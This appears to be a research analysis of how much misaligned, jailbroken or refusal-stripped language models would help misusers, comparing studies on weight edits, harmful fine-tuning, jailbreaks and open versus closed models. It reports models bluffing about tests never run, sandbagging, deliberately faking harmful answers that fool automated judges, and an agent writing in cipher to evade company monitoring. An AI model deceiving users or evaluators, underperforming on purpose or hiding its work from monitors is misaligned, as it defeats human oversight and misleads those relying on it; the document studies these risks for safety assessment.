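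The cheating GPT-4o did substantially worse than its honest counterpart on all three. The cheating o3-mini did too, except that it didn't invent more facts about recent events. During training, its tendency to bluff about tools rose, while its honest counterpart's fell.

A misuser wouldn't care about the safety checks, but the bluffing would be a handicap. Someone who asked such a model whether their malware worked might get a confident report of a test the model never ran. This kind of model is polite and would do well in a quick trial, so its user could rely on it for some time before discovering the problem. With malware, at least, the user can check by running the program.

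### When bad advice would reach a misuser

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on subtly wrong medical advice, and someone steals it to get help with a poison. Its answers could be right or wrong, depending on what it learned from the training. In every training example, an innocent person asks a question and receives an answer that is both false and harmful to them. At least three lessons fit those examples equally well, and they lead to different behaviour with a misuser.

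| What the model learned | Innocent question | Request for harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| To give wrong answers | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| To act against its user | Harmful advice | Wrong answer or refusal |
| To cause harm to people generally | Harmful advice | Probably a correct answer |

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that they could strengthen or weaken. Strengthening one, which they called the "toxic persona", made the model recommend more crimes but didn't make it less accurate. Strengthening another, related to sarcasm and satire, made it less accurate. This is some evidence that malice and falsehood are at least partly separate inside the model, and that training can increase one more than the other.

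The effects varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were notably less likely to give wrong answers than models trained on bad advice, and they talked more about wanting control or invading people's privacy. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended fewer crimes than those trained on obviously wrong advice. A model trained on insecure code may therefore be closer to the third row of the table, and one trained on subtle medical errors closer to the first, but this is a guess based on behaviour on mostly innocent questions.

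Errors also spread unevenly between subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. More than 40% of its answers were misaligned, compared with fewer than 5% before fine-tuning. The rate was generally highest on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, and lower on questions about the model's outlook or everyday relationships. A question about poison is close to medicine, so the thief in the example would probably encounter the fault often. Someone using the same model to write phishing emails might rarely notice it.

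EMERGE supports the idea that inaccuracy spreads. Six of its eight models made things up more often on subjects outside their training data. The increases were between 20% and 73% of the maximum possible for each model, though some of this could be due to lost knowledge.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tried to separate lying from ignorance. They tested models by first asking a plain question to find out what the model believed, then asking again in a situation that pressured it to say something else. On one part of the test, a small Llama model trained on wrong mathematics scored 34 for honesty, compared with 57 for a copy trained on correct mathematics. Training on wrong medical advice lowered the score from 55 to 38.

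In a further experiment, the Shanghai team mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data. When 1% of the data was wrong answers, a small Qwen model's honesty fell by a quarter from the original model's level, while the Llama model's fell by only 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that between 1% and 5% can cause substantial dishonesty in unrelated, high-stakes settings. The wrong answers hardly affected ability. When they made up 20% of the data, the Llama model scored within two points of its control on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, so its dishonesty apparently didn't come from a loss of knowledge.

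However, these lies were mostly not aimed at the person giving the instructions, and a fall in honesty makes a model less useful to that person only to the extent that it deceives them. In one of the team's examples, a model selling a product assures customers that the product is healthy, despite having information that investigators found harmful substances in it. That lie would help a fraudster. Training on insecure code also nearly halved the Llama model's honesty score on the disinformation part of the test, from 71 to 37, and the less honest model may well be more useful to someone who wants disinformation.

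The Shanghai team's results on sandbagging are largely inconclusive. The Llama model sandbagged in 36% of cases after training on correct medical advice (the control), 24% after subtly wrong advice and 52% after severely wrong advice. Judging by these percentages, the test seems to have had about 33 questions. If so, the model sandbagged on four fewer questions than the control after subtly wrong advice and five more after severely wrong advice.

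A model trained to give faulty answers may also give a correct one because it fails to identify the request as harmful. In the work on strategic dishonesty, researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, to give wrong answers to mathematics problems about harmful subjects and right answers to all others. The model often treated the harmful problems as ordinary mathematics and solved them correctly. A model trained to mislead criminals would presumably make the same mistake with any criminal's request that looks harmless.

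### Whether the user would notice

Some false answers are easy to catch. In one example from *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, QwQ-32B faked a harmful answer by describing how to make two chemicals that don't exist, Neuroxin-9 and Cyanide-12. A chemist would see this immediately, and a novice could find out by searching for the names. Such a search wouldn't reveal a wrong quantity in an otherwise correct method.

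The paper asserts that non-experts can't verify such answers but reports no trial with people. The claim is plausible for the harder cases. If a textbook covers the point, a novice could check the answer against it, but that part of their success would then come from the textbook.

An expert would catch more of the errors but also needs the model less, so false advice does the most damage to the users who would gain the most from an accurate model. Someone in between, such as a person with a chemistry degree but no experience with the particular substance, might notice that a step looks odd without knowing how to correct it. They could still use a misleading model as a source of ideas, but they would have to do a lot of checking.

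A misuser who has another model check the answers may still be misled. The researchers told their models to write answers that looked harmful but were deliberately flawed, then scored them with automatic judges commonly used in jailbreak research. Every judge was fooled by at least some models, and the more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The judges included StrongREJECT and HarmScore, which, according to the paper, are meant to distinguish accurate help from mere compliance. StrongREJECT failed even with GPT-5 mini as the judge. A strong model explicitly told to look for factual errors might do better, if it agreed to help.

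Asking the same question repeatedly could also expose some errors. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, as in the earlier example of subtly bad advice, and never repeats a wrong answer. In ten tries, the correct answer appears at least twice with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 0.85. A complete novice could then identify it as the only answer that recurs.

Comparing a model's repeated answers exposes errors only if the errors vary from one answer to the next. A model that has learned a particular falsehood, such as one trained on synthetic documents about a false world, will repeat it, which makes the falsehood look more reliable. The method also works better for short answers, because two long plans almost never match exactly and a novice can't tell which differences matter.

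Someone who holds the weights can also inspect the model's internal activity. The researchers trained a simple detector on this activity in three models with about 32 billion parameters. It flagged over 99% of their fake harmful answers and less than 5% of their answers to ordinary requests, but was much less reliable on smaller models. The researchers had told the models in these experiments to deceive. A model with false beliefs isn't lying in the same sense, so it might well escape detection.

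### Prompting or retraining the fault away

A misuser who knows about a fault might be able to remove it. Faults that come from the prompt are the easiest to remove. For example, the sandbagging in Opus 4.5 depended largely on a goal in its instructions. Faults in the weights respond less predictably to instructions. An instruction partly restored the compassion of helpful-only models, but most of those models ignored an instruction to refuse. Slocum and colleagues found that telling a model to disregard an implanted belief usually weakened the belief only slightly.

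Retraining works better, at least for reducing broad hostility. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on a small amount of correct data. The hostility almost disappeared, whether the new data were secure code or good health advice. OpenAI later got a similar result without retraining by restoring the internal pattern most closely associated with the model's role as an assistant. In all the misaligned models tested, misalignment and incoherence both fell below 1%.

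These results show that the harm to an organism's general conduct can be shallow, but they are less encouraging for someone who wants truthful answers on one dangerous subject. After the retraining, some other kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original level. The copy retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Correct data from another subject seems to suppress the general hostility but leave more of the original fault than correct data from the same subject does.

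A misuser might need correct data on a dangerous subject to retrain a model that gives false advice about it, and anyone who has enough of that data has less need of the model. General retraining might correct some of the false advice, but the misuser would have trouble finding out how much, because checking the answers requires the same knowledge.

Retraining can have side effects too. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned its helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless material written by people, misalignment rose to as much as three times its earlier level, mostly through more of the same unprompted insults and dangerous suggestions. Retraining a hostile model into a good assistant might also bring back some of its refusals, since refusing was part of the good assistant's behavior. Neither of the two repairs at OpenAI tested this, because the researchers wanted a model that was safe again.

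Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is similarly hard to detect. If a model sandbags on ordinary subjects, a misuser could compare its scores with the published scores of the model it came from and see whether retraining had closed the gap. A model that sandbags only on dangerous subjects would show no gap on those tests, and a user who got mediocre answers could easily conclude that the model wasn't capable of better ones.

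## Misalignment training compared with removing refusals directly

A misuser who steals a misaligned model may have to find its faults and train them away. Someone who wants a model that never refuses could instead take the ordinary version and remove only the refusals. If removing refusals works well and does little damage to the model, a misuser has no reason to choose misalignment training, and a misaligned checkpoint is worth having only if the ordinary version is harder to get.

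### How thoroughly each route removes refusals

Three methods target only refusals. A jailbreak gets past them through the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning trains a model to comply with requests it used to refuse. A direct weight edit suppresses refusals without further training.

Models whose refusals are removed this way can comply with almost every request. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, asked 27 models for help with terrorism and reported the results in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. The two models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, while 57% of responses across all 27 models were full refusals. The article also cites a case in which removing the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter open model cost less than $200 and left it refusing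 about 1% of requests.

Misalignment training is much less thorough than removing refusals directly. Seven of the eight models in EMERGE kept most of their safe replies to dangerous prompts, and only Ministral came anywhere near a model with its refusals removed. The two tests used different prompts, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the aim of the training matters. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average on StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1, even though the researchers selected the most harmful version that each method produced. After attacks designed to remove refusals, it scored 0.85. Misalignment training presumably falls between the two, because its data are harmful but mostly don't teach the model to answer forbidden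 requests.

### Two routes compared on six models

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) compared harmful fine-tuning with a direct weight edit. He tested three ordinary models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and a reasoning version of each. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, and the percentage of general performance it lost, averaged over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

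| Model | Refused originally | Refused after fine-tuning | Refused after edit | Performance lost, fine-tuning | Performance lost, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2 | 34.8 | 70.6 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
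| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

Misalignment training removed refusals about as well as removing them directly. Each method did better on three models, and both left the models refusing a little under a third of the requests on average, so neither reliably produced a helpful-only model.

The two methods differed much more in how they affected the models' general performance. Fine-tuning reduced it by an average of 13.4%, and the weight edit reduced it by 2.2%. In Halloran's figures, fine-tuning did more damage in every model except the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, though he writes that it did so in every model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B also still refused 70.6% of the requests after the edit.

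The gap in hallucination was even wider. Halloran had the models summarise long city council meetings and counted the summaries that contradicted the record. About 34% of the original models' summaries did so, compared with about 76% after fine-tuning and about 33% after the weight edit. On a test of common misconceptions, the error rate rose by 8.9 percentage points after fine-tuning and 3.6 after the edit. A misuser who relied on one of the fine-tuned models to summarise technical documents would get a lot of false information, even if the documents were correct.

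Halloran also tested the models on two harmful tasks. In one, the models wrote jailbreaks against other models, and the edited versions did better than the fine-tuned ones in ten of twelve comparisons. In four of the six comparisons between reasoning models, fine-tuning made the model worse at writing jailbreaks than the original. The other task was to help with cyberattacks. The edited version did better for all six models, but by less than one percentage point for three of them, and about two-thirds of the total difference came from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Another model judged whether each answer would help an attacker, and nobody ran the attacks.

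Almost all of the fine-tuning data were harmless text unrelated to any request, with a small proportion of harmful examples mixed in, so the damage can't all be attributed to the harmful content. Instruction-following suffered most, falling from an average score of 66 to 36, while general knowledge fell only from 69 to 61. Training a chat model mainly on passages of ordinary prose could well have this effect by itself. Halloran didn't train a control model on the harmless text alone, so his results don't show how much of the damage came from the harmful examples.

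Halloran, too, compares two ways of removing refusals, a weight edit and fine-tuning, and includes no misaligned models. Misalignment training compares well with both at preserving ability. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on harmful data lost an average of 1.4 points, closer to the loss from Halloran's weight edit than to that from his fine-tuning. For a misuser, the drawbacks of misalignment training are that it leaves some refusals in place, makes the model less coherent and risks false answers.

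### Bringing the refusals back

Another experiment by Halloran bears on whether a misuser could repair a damaged or hostile model without making it refuse again. He fine-tuned the six weight-edited models on good, harmless examples of following instructions. Refusals increased in every model. The three ordinary models recovered 40% to 70% of their original safeguards, by his measure, and one of the reasoning models then refused more often than before the edit.

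Halloran presents this as a defence, and it also lowered the models' success at writing jailbreaks, though their ability to help with cyberattacks fell in only half of the cases. It is also a warning for anyone trying to retrain a misaligned model into a useful assistant. However, the models in this experiment weren't misaligned, so the effect on a misaligned model could be weaker or stronger.

### What careful fine-tuning costs

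Halloran used one version of harmful fine-tuning, and another version might do less damage. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering, with many variations of each, to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the variation that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%.

Under that limit, every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 with at least one kind of tampering. Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusals without doing as much damage as it did in Halloran's experiments. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similarly high scores. The nine kinds of tampering didn't include the direct weight edit, so these results can't show whether careful fine-tuning matches it.

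Without the limit, the version that looks most harmful could be nearly useless. Qwen3-8B originally answered 59% of the test questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 18% after the researchers fine-tuned it only for the highest possible StrongREJECT score. A misuser who chose among models by how readily they answered might pick this version.

The 10% limit applies to a single test, so a model that meets it may still have lost other abilities. Halloran's fine-tuned Qwen3-4B lost about 7% of its score on a similar knowledge test but 37% of its instruction-following score. Hossain and colleagues found that when scores on their main test fell by at least 10%, other abilities usually fell by at least 10% too, but that doesn't establish that other abilities hold up whenever the main score does.

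*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for Halloran's ranking. It reports that a direct weight edit preserved the quality of models' answers to harmless open questions better than fine-tuning did. It also estimates each model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model answers by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. This is roughly C × A in the formula used earlier, without the coherence term.

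The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after someone removes the safeguards. It grew with model size in the Llama and Qwen families, which ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Larger models know more, so removing the same refusals exposes more ability. If misalignment training weakened a frontier model's refusals by as much as it weakened Ministral's, far more dangerous knowledge would become available. But exam accuracy may overstate how well a model trained to give bad advice would answer dangerous requests.

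It is also unclear how cleanly anyone can remove refusals from the largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center article describes successful removal from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, but says that the result at that scale is uncertain and that performance often suffers. Halloran's 2.2% comes from models of no more than 14 billion parameters, so a misuser may get a worse result with a frontier model.

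### A model that misleads whoever removes its refusals

Removing refusals directly could also produce a model that answers everything wrongly. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence developed at Microsoft that is meant to do this. Russinovich trained open models to behave almost normally until someone removes their refusals, and then to give fluent answers with critical details wrong.

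The defence met the study's criteria in seven of the eight models tested. After an attack on these seven models' refusals, the judges considered 51% to 90% of the models' answers to hazardous requests fatally flawed. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack.

A model with this defence resembles a model organism with a trigger. A copy with its refusals removed could be worse for a misuser than an openly hostile model, because it is polite, compliant and coherent. If developers adopted such defences widely, removing refusals would no longer reliably produce a helpful-only model. But Russinovich mainly tested attackers who had no other source of correct information. Someone who could verify some of the answers might detect the deception or train it away, and he leaves most such attacks for later work.

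### Stronger models lose less when jailbroken

A misuser without access to the weights has to rely on jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much jailbreaks reduce Claude models' abilities. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five tests of biology and other science, using harmless questions with known answers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined misuser would.

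The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Most of the loss in Opus came from one test, on planning DNA cloning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without a jailbreak and with one, averaged over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
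| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biosecurity-related knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Cloning scenarios | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

The jailbroken Opus lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning questions but only 3.5% on average across the other four tests. On all five, it still did better than the somewhat older Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. A misuser may therefore get more from a strong model through a jailbreak that reduces its accuracy than from a weaker model that answers freely.

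Much of the difference between the models comes from how well they decode disguised text. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, and Haiku often failed to work out what it was being asked. The loss also grew as jailbreaks added more text to the question.

Performance fell more on questions that demanded reasoning than on questions that mainly required recall. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on the graduate-level science test, where reasoning before answering helped most, and 12.0% on the test of biosecurity-related knowledge, where it hardly helped at all. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak may use up capacity that the model needs for the problem, and that small errors then build up over several steps, but they didn't test this explanation. They regard the pattern as suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differ in subject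 and length.

A preliminary experiment with an agent is consistent with this. The model had to complete open-ended biology tasks by using tools and delegating work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, though individual losses ranged from under 2% to about 76%.

This agent was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, which would comply without a jailbreak. It scored 58.6% when run without one. The 40% loss therefore came from working under the jailbreaks, several of which required the agent to write in cipher to evade a company's monitoring. It didn't do this consistently, so a real monitor would have detected much of what it was doing. A thief running the same model on private machines would have no monitor to evade and could use the model's full capability.

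### From prompts to changed weights

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Zhu and colleagues say a safety case should not rely on the claim that a jailbroken model is too impaired to be dangerous, because the loss of ability shrinks as models improve and the strongest attackers can avoid most of it. The most effective jailbreak they tested got past Anthropic's filters at least 92% of the time, and with it Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. They recommend counting on a loss of ability only after measuring it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

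Their numbers are weak evidence about misaligned models, because jailbreaks and weight changes impair a model in different ways. A jailbreak gives the model extra work, such as decoding a cipher, and the impairment ends when the user stops using it. Changing the weights adds no such work, but any damage from the training stays and can affect every answer, including answers to harmless questions. Skill with ciphers helps a model perform well under a jailbreak, but there is no obvious reason it would help the model keep its abilities during fine-tuning.

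Larger misaligned models were somewhat more coherent in the study by Turner and colleagues, but fine-tuning badly damaged the two large Qwen models that Costa and Vicente tested, so the trend with capability may not generalize.

The advice about safety cases generalizes better than the numbers. To argue that a stored misaligned version of a frontier model needs less protection because the training damaged it, a laboratory would have to test that checkpoint on the tasks that worry it most. An average could be misleading, since Opus's losses ranged from none on laboratory protocols to a quarter on cloning. The laboratory is well placed to run these tests because it also has the original model and often a helpful-only version.

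### Unlocking ability and adding it

A model can become more useful to a misuser by starting to share what it already knows or by learning something new.

Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests, and 80% of its answers are correct, so it gives a useful answer 4% of the time. Removing all of its refusals without damaging it would raise that figure to 80%, a twentyfold increase, without teaching the model anything new. Further training that raised its accuracy from 80% to 90% would make it more capable but increase useful answers by only an eighth.

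The helpful-only version lets researchers separate the two effects. The difference in performance between the safety-trained original and the helpful-only version is the ability that refusals blocked. Any improvement beyond the helpful-only version must come from new skills, better tools or better ways of drawing out what the model knows.

Misalignment training on bad advice can weaken a model's refusals and so give misusers access to abilities it already has, but it adds almost no new ability. Reinforcement learning on real programming tasks might both weaken refusals and add new ability.

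### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

In 2025, before releasing the weights of its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately tried to add dangerous skills to the larger, 120-billion-parameter version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which was meant to estimate how much harm an expert attacker could do with the model. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to simulate an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

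The team first trained a version of the model that refused almost nothing. Its scores on general tests, such as graduate-level science, stayed about the same, which is further evidence that a skilled developer can remove refusals without much damage to a model's general abilities. The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser better.

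In biology the scores rose substantially. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and the specially trained version scored higher than they did. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of the browser, so much of it came from ability the model already had or information it found on the web. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Taking its most common answer from several attempts at each question didn't help either.

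The original model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on hacking puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. When the model had to carry out a whole attack in a simulated computer network, every version scored zero unless it received hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The model had already had extensive training in this kind of work, and a little more training on hacking did not fix those weaknesses.

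OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, its closed model, which it had judged below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. In biology, the specially trained gpt-oss beat a helpful-only o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On a further set of tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3.

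The fine-tuned gpt-oss was usually the best open model in biology, but not by much. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser on the SecureBio tests. On most of the internal tests, at least one existing open model was already about as good as the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological ability available to misusers but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

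The comparison with other open models probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage. OpenAI didn't give those models the same special training, and it used jailbreaks to get past some of their refusals, which may have lowered their scores. Other limitations could have led it to underestimate the danger. The training dataset was fairly small and the tools were simple, and a real attacker might have found a better combination. OpenAI was also assessing a product it wanted to release, although working with SecureBio provided some outside scrutiny.

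These results are from mid-2025 models, and newer open models can do more. The Combating Terrorism Center article cites a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, whose developer released the weights in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that comparing each release only with existing models could allow small advances to add up to a dangerous level, without any single release appearing to make much difference.

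## What a stolen or published checkpoint adds to what misusers already have

A misaligned model, even one that works well, doesn't help a misuser who can already download a better one. A checkpoint's marginal uplift is its value to a particular person for a particular task, minus the value of the best other model that person could use, or zero if the difference is negative.

Suppose the best open model, with its refusals removed, succeeds at some harmful task 30% of the time. The table gives invented success rates for four other models.

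| Model | Chance of success | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Small published organism | 5% | 0 |
| Organism built on the leading open model | 25% | 0 |
| Stolen organism built on a frontier model | 45% | 15 points |
| Stolen helpful-only version of the same frontier model | 60% | 30 points |

Misalignment training reduced the frontier model's success rate by a quarter, which halved its marginal uplift. In general, a stolen organism adds something only if it keeps more than O ÷ F of the helpful-only frontier model's value, where F is that value and O is the value of the best open model. In this example, it has to keep more than half. As open models improve, O rises, and an organism must keep more of that value to be worth stealing.

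### A small organism built on an open model

The open organisms described earlier mostly have between half a billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone who can download one can also download the model it was made from and remove the refusals directly, which takes little compute and removes them more thoroughly than misalignment training does. They could also use a newer and much stronger open model. A small organism therefore adds close to no uplift for almost any task.

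A small misaligned model can run on cheap, private hardware, but so can ordinary small models, which improve quickly. One study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. A model organism made from a 2024 model is already well behind what a misuser could run at home.

Some checkpoints could add to what misusers already have. If researchers train a model organism to have a dangerous ability, the uplift depends on how much better it is at that ability than other models, and even a small model could matter in a narrow field. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* found that a weak unrestricted model can also add to misuse when someone combines it with a stronger safe one.

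Misalignment itself is useful for another kind of misuse. An attacker might pass off a coding model that inserts security holes as an ordinary assistant. A helpful-only model would be less suitable because it would write safe code for its users. But someone capable of distributing the misaligned model could probably train one, so a published checkpoint would mostly save them work.

### An organism built on a leading open model

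Researchers also build model organisms from the strongest open models, as Haroen and colleagues did with Kimi K2.6. Such an organism could be a serious tool for misusers, but so could the original model.

The best open models are now only months behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

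In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures how far two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trail the best closed models at hacking. On 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to be catching up. AISI warns against applying these results to other abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI used a different measure and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.

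*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, because their makers often run Chinese models through other companies' services, which can make the models perform worse.

A misuser wouldn't always need to remove the refusals. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 as its developer released it. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, although CAISI didn't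 check whether the answers were correct. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. A misuser running the model privately could avoid this loss of detail by changing the weights instead, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Kimi K3, released a month later, is stronger. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and was designed with a way through. On 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

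An organism built on one of these models must therefore be compared with the same model without its refusals. The organism probably refuses more and makes less sense, and it may give false answers, so its marginal uplift is again about zero. This could change if its makers also taught it something useful, as reinforcement learning on real programming tasks might do. They would need to test for such gains before publishing the organism.

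### What models did for novices in a laboratory

Trials that compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet give a rough upper bound on how much that model adds over other models. If a model helps someone little more than a search engine does, it can't help much more than another model does, unless using the other model is worse than using none.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked individually and without guidance on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models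 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

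The more detailed results suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

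The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as people without it. Hong and colleagues think novices may be unable to recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models weren't trained to mislead, and one that had been would presumably have helped less.

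A trial of models from mid-2025 can't settle how much current ones help. At the start of the trial, participants could use models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores highest of those three, at 147.3, while the open model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but a misuser can probably now download a better model than any of the three. People have also had another year to learn how to use such models, and some newer systems have special tools for biology. But the researchers provided a full laboratory and all the materials, which a real misuser would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

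Newer test results don't show whether models help novices complete laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering questions about laboratory problems. But models already did well on such tests before the trial, and few of the novices who used them then finished the work.

### A stolen frontier checkpoint

Theft matters most when the organism comes from a model much better than anything a misuser could download. The size of that gap depends on the task. The next table compares CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model. The last column shows how much of its score a misaligned version of Mythos Preview would have to lose to fall to GLM-5.2's level.

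| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Loss that would remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 2% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 48% |
| Writing exploits | 21.4 | 57.2 | 63% |

On the science questions, the difference between the two models is within the margin of error, and even the average loss of 1.4 points that Domingues and colleagues measured after misalignment training would remove almost all of it. On exploits, a misaligned version could lose much of its ability and still be the better tool. Kimi K3 has since narrowed that gap by scoring 32% on the exploit test, so a loss of about 44% would erase the remaining advantage. This figure is rough because GLM-5.2 also scored a little higher in that evaluation. The comparison also leaves out any refusals that the misaligned version has kept, and a loss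 of coherence could reduce performance more in a long attack than in a test.

Mythos Preview has a more capable successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5, has the same weights. The difference is a set of filters that block requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, and these would not restrict someone who stole the weights.

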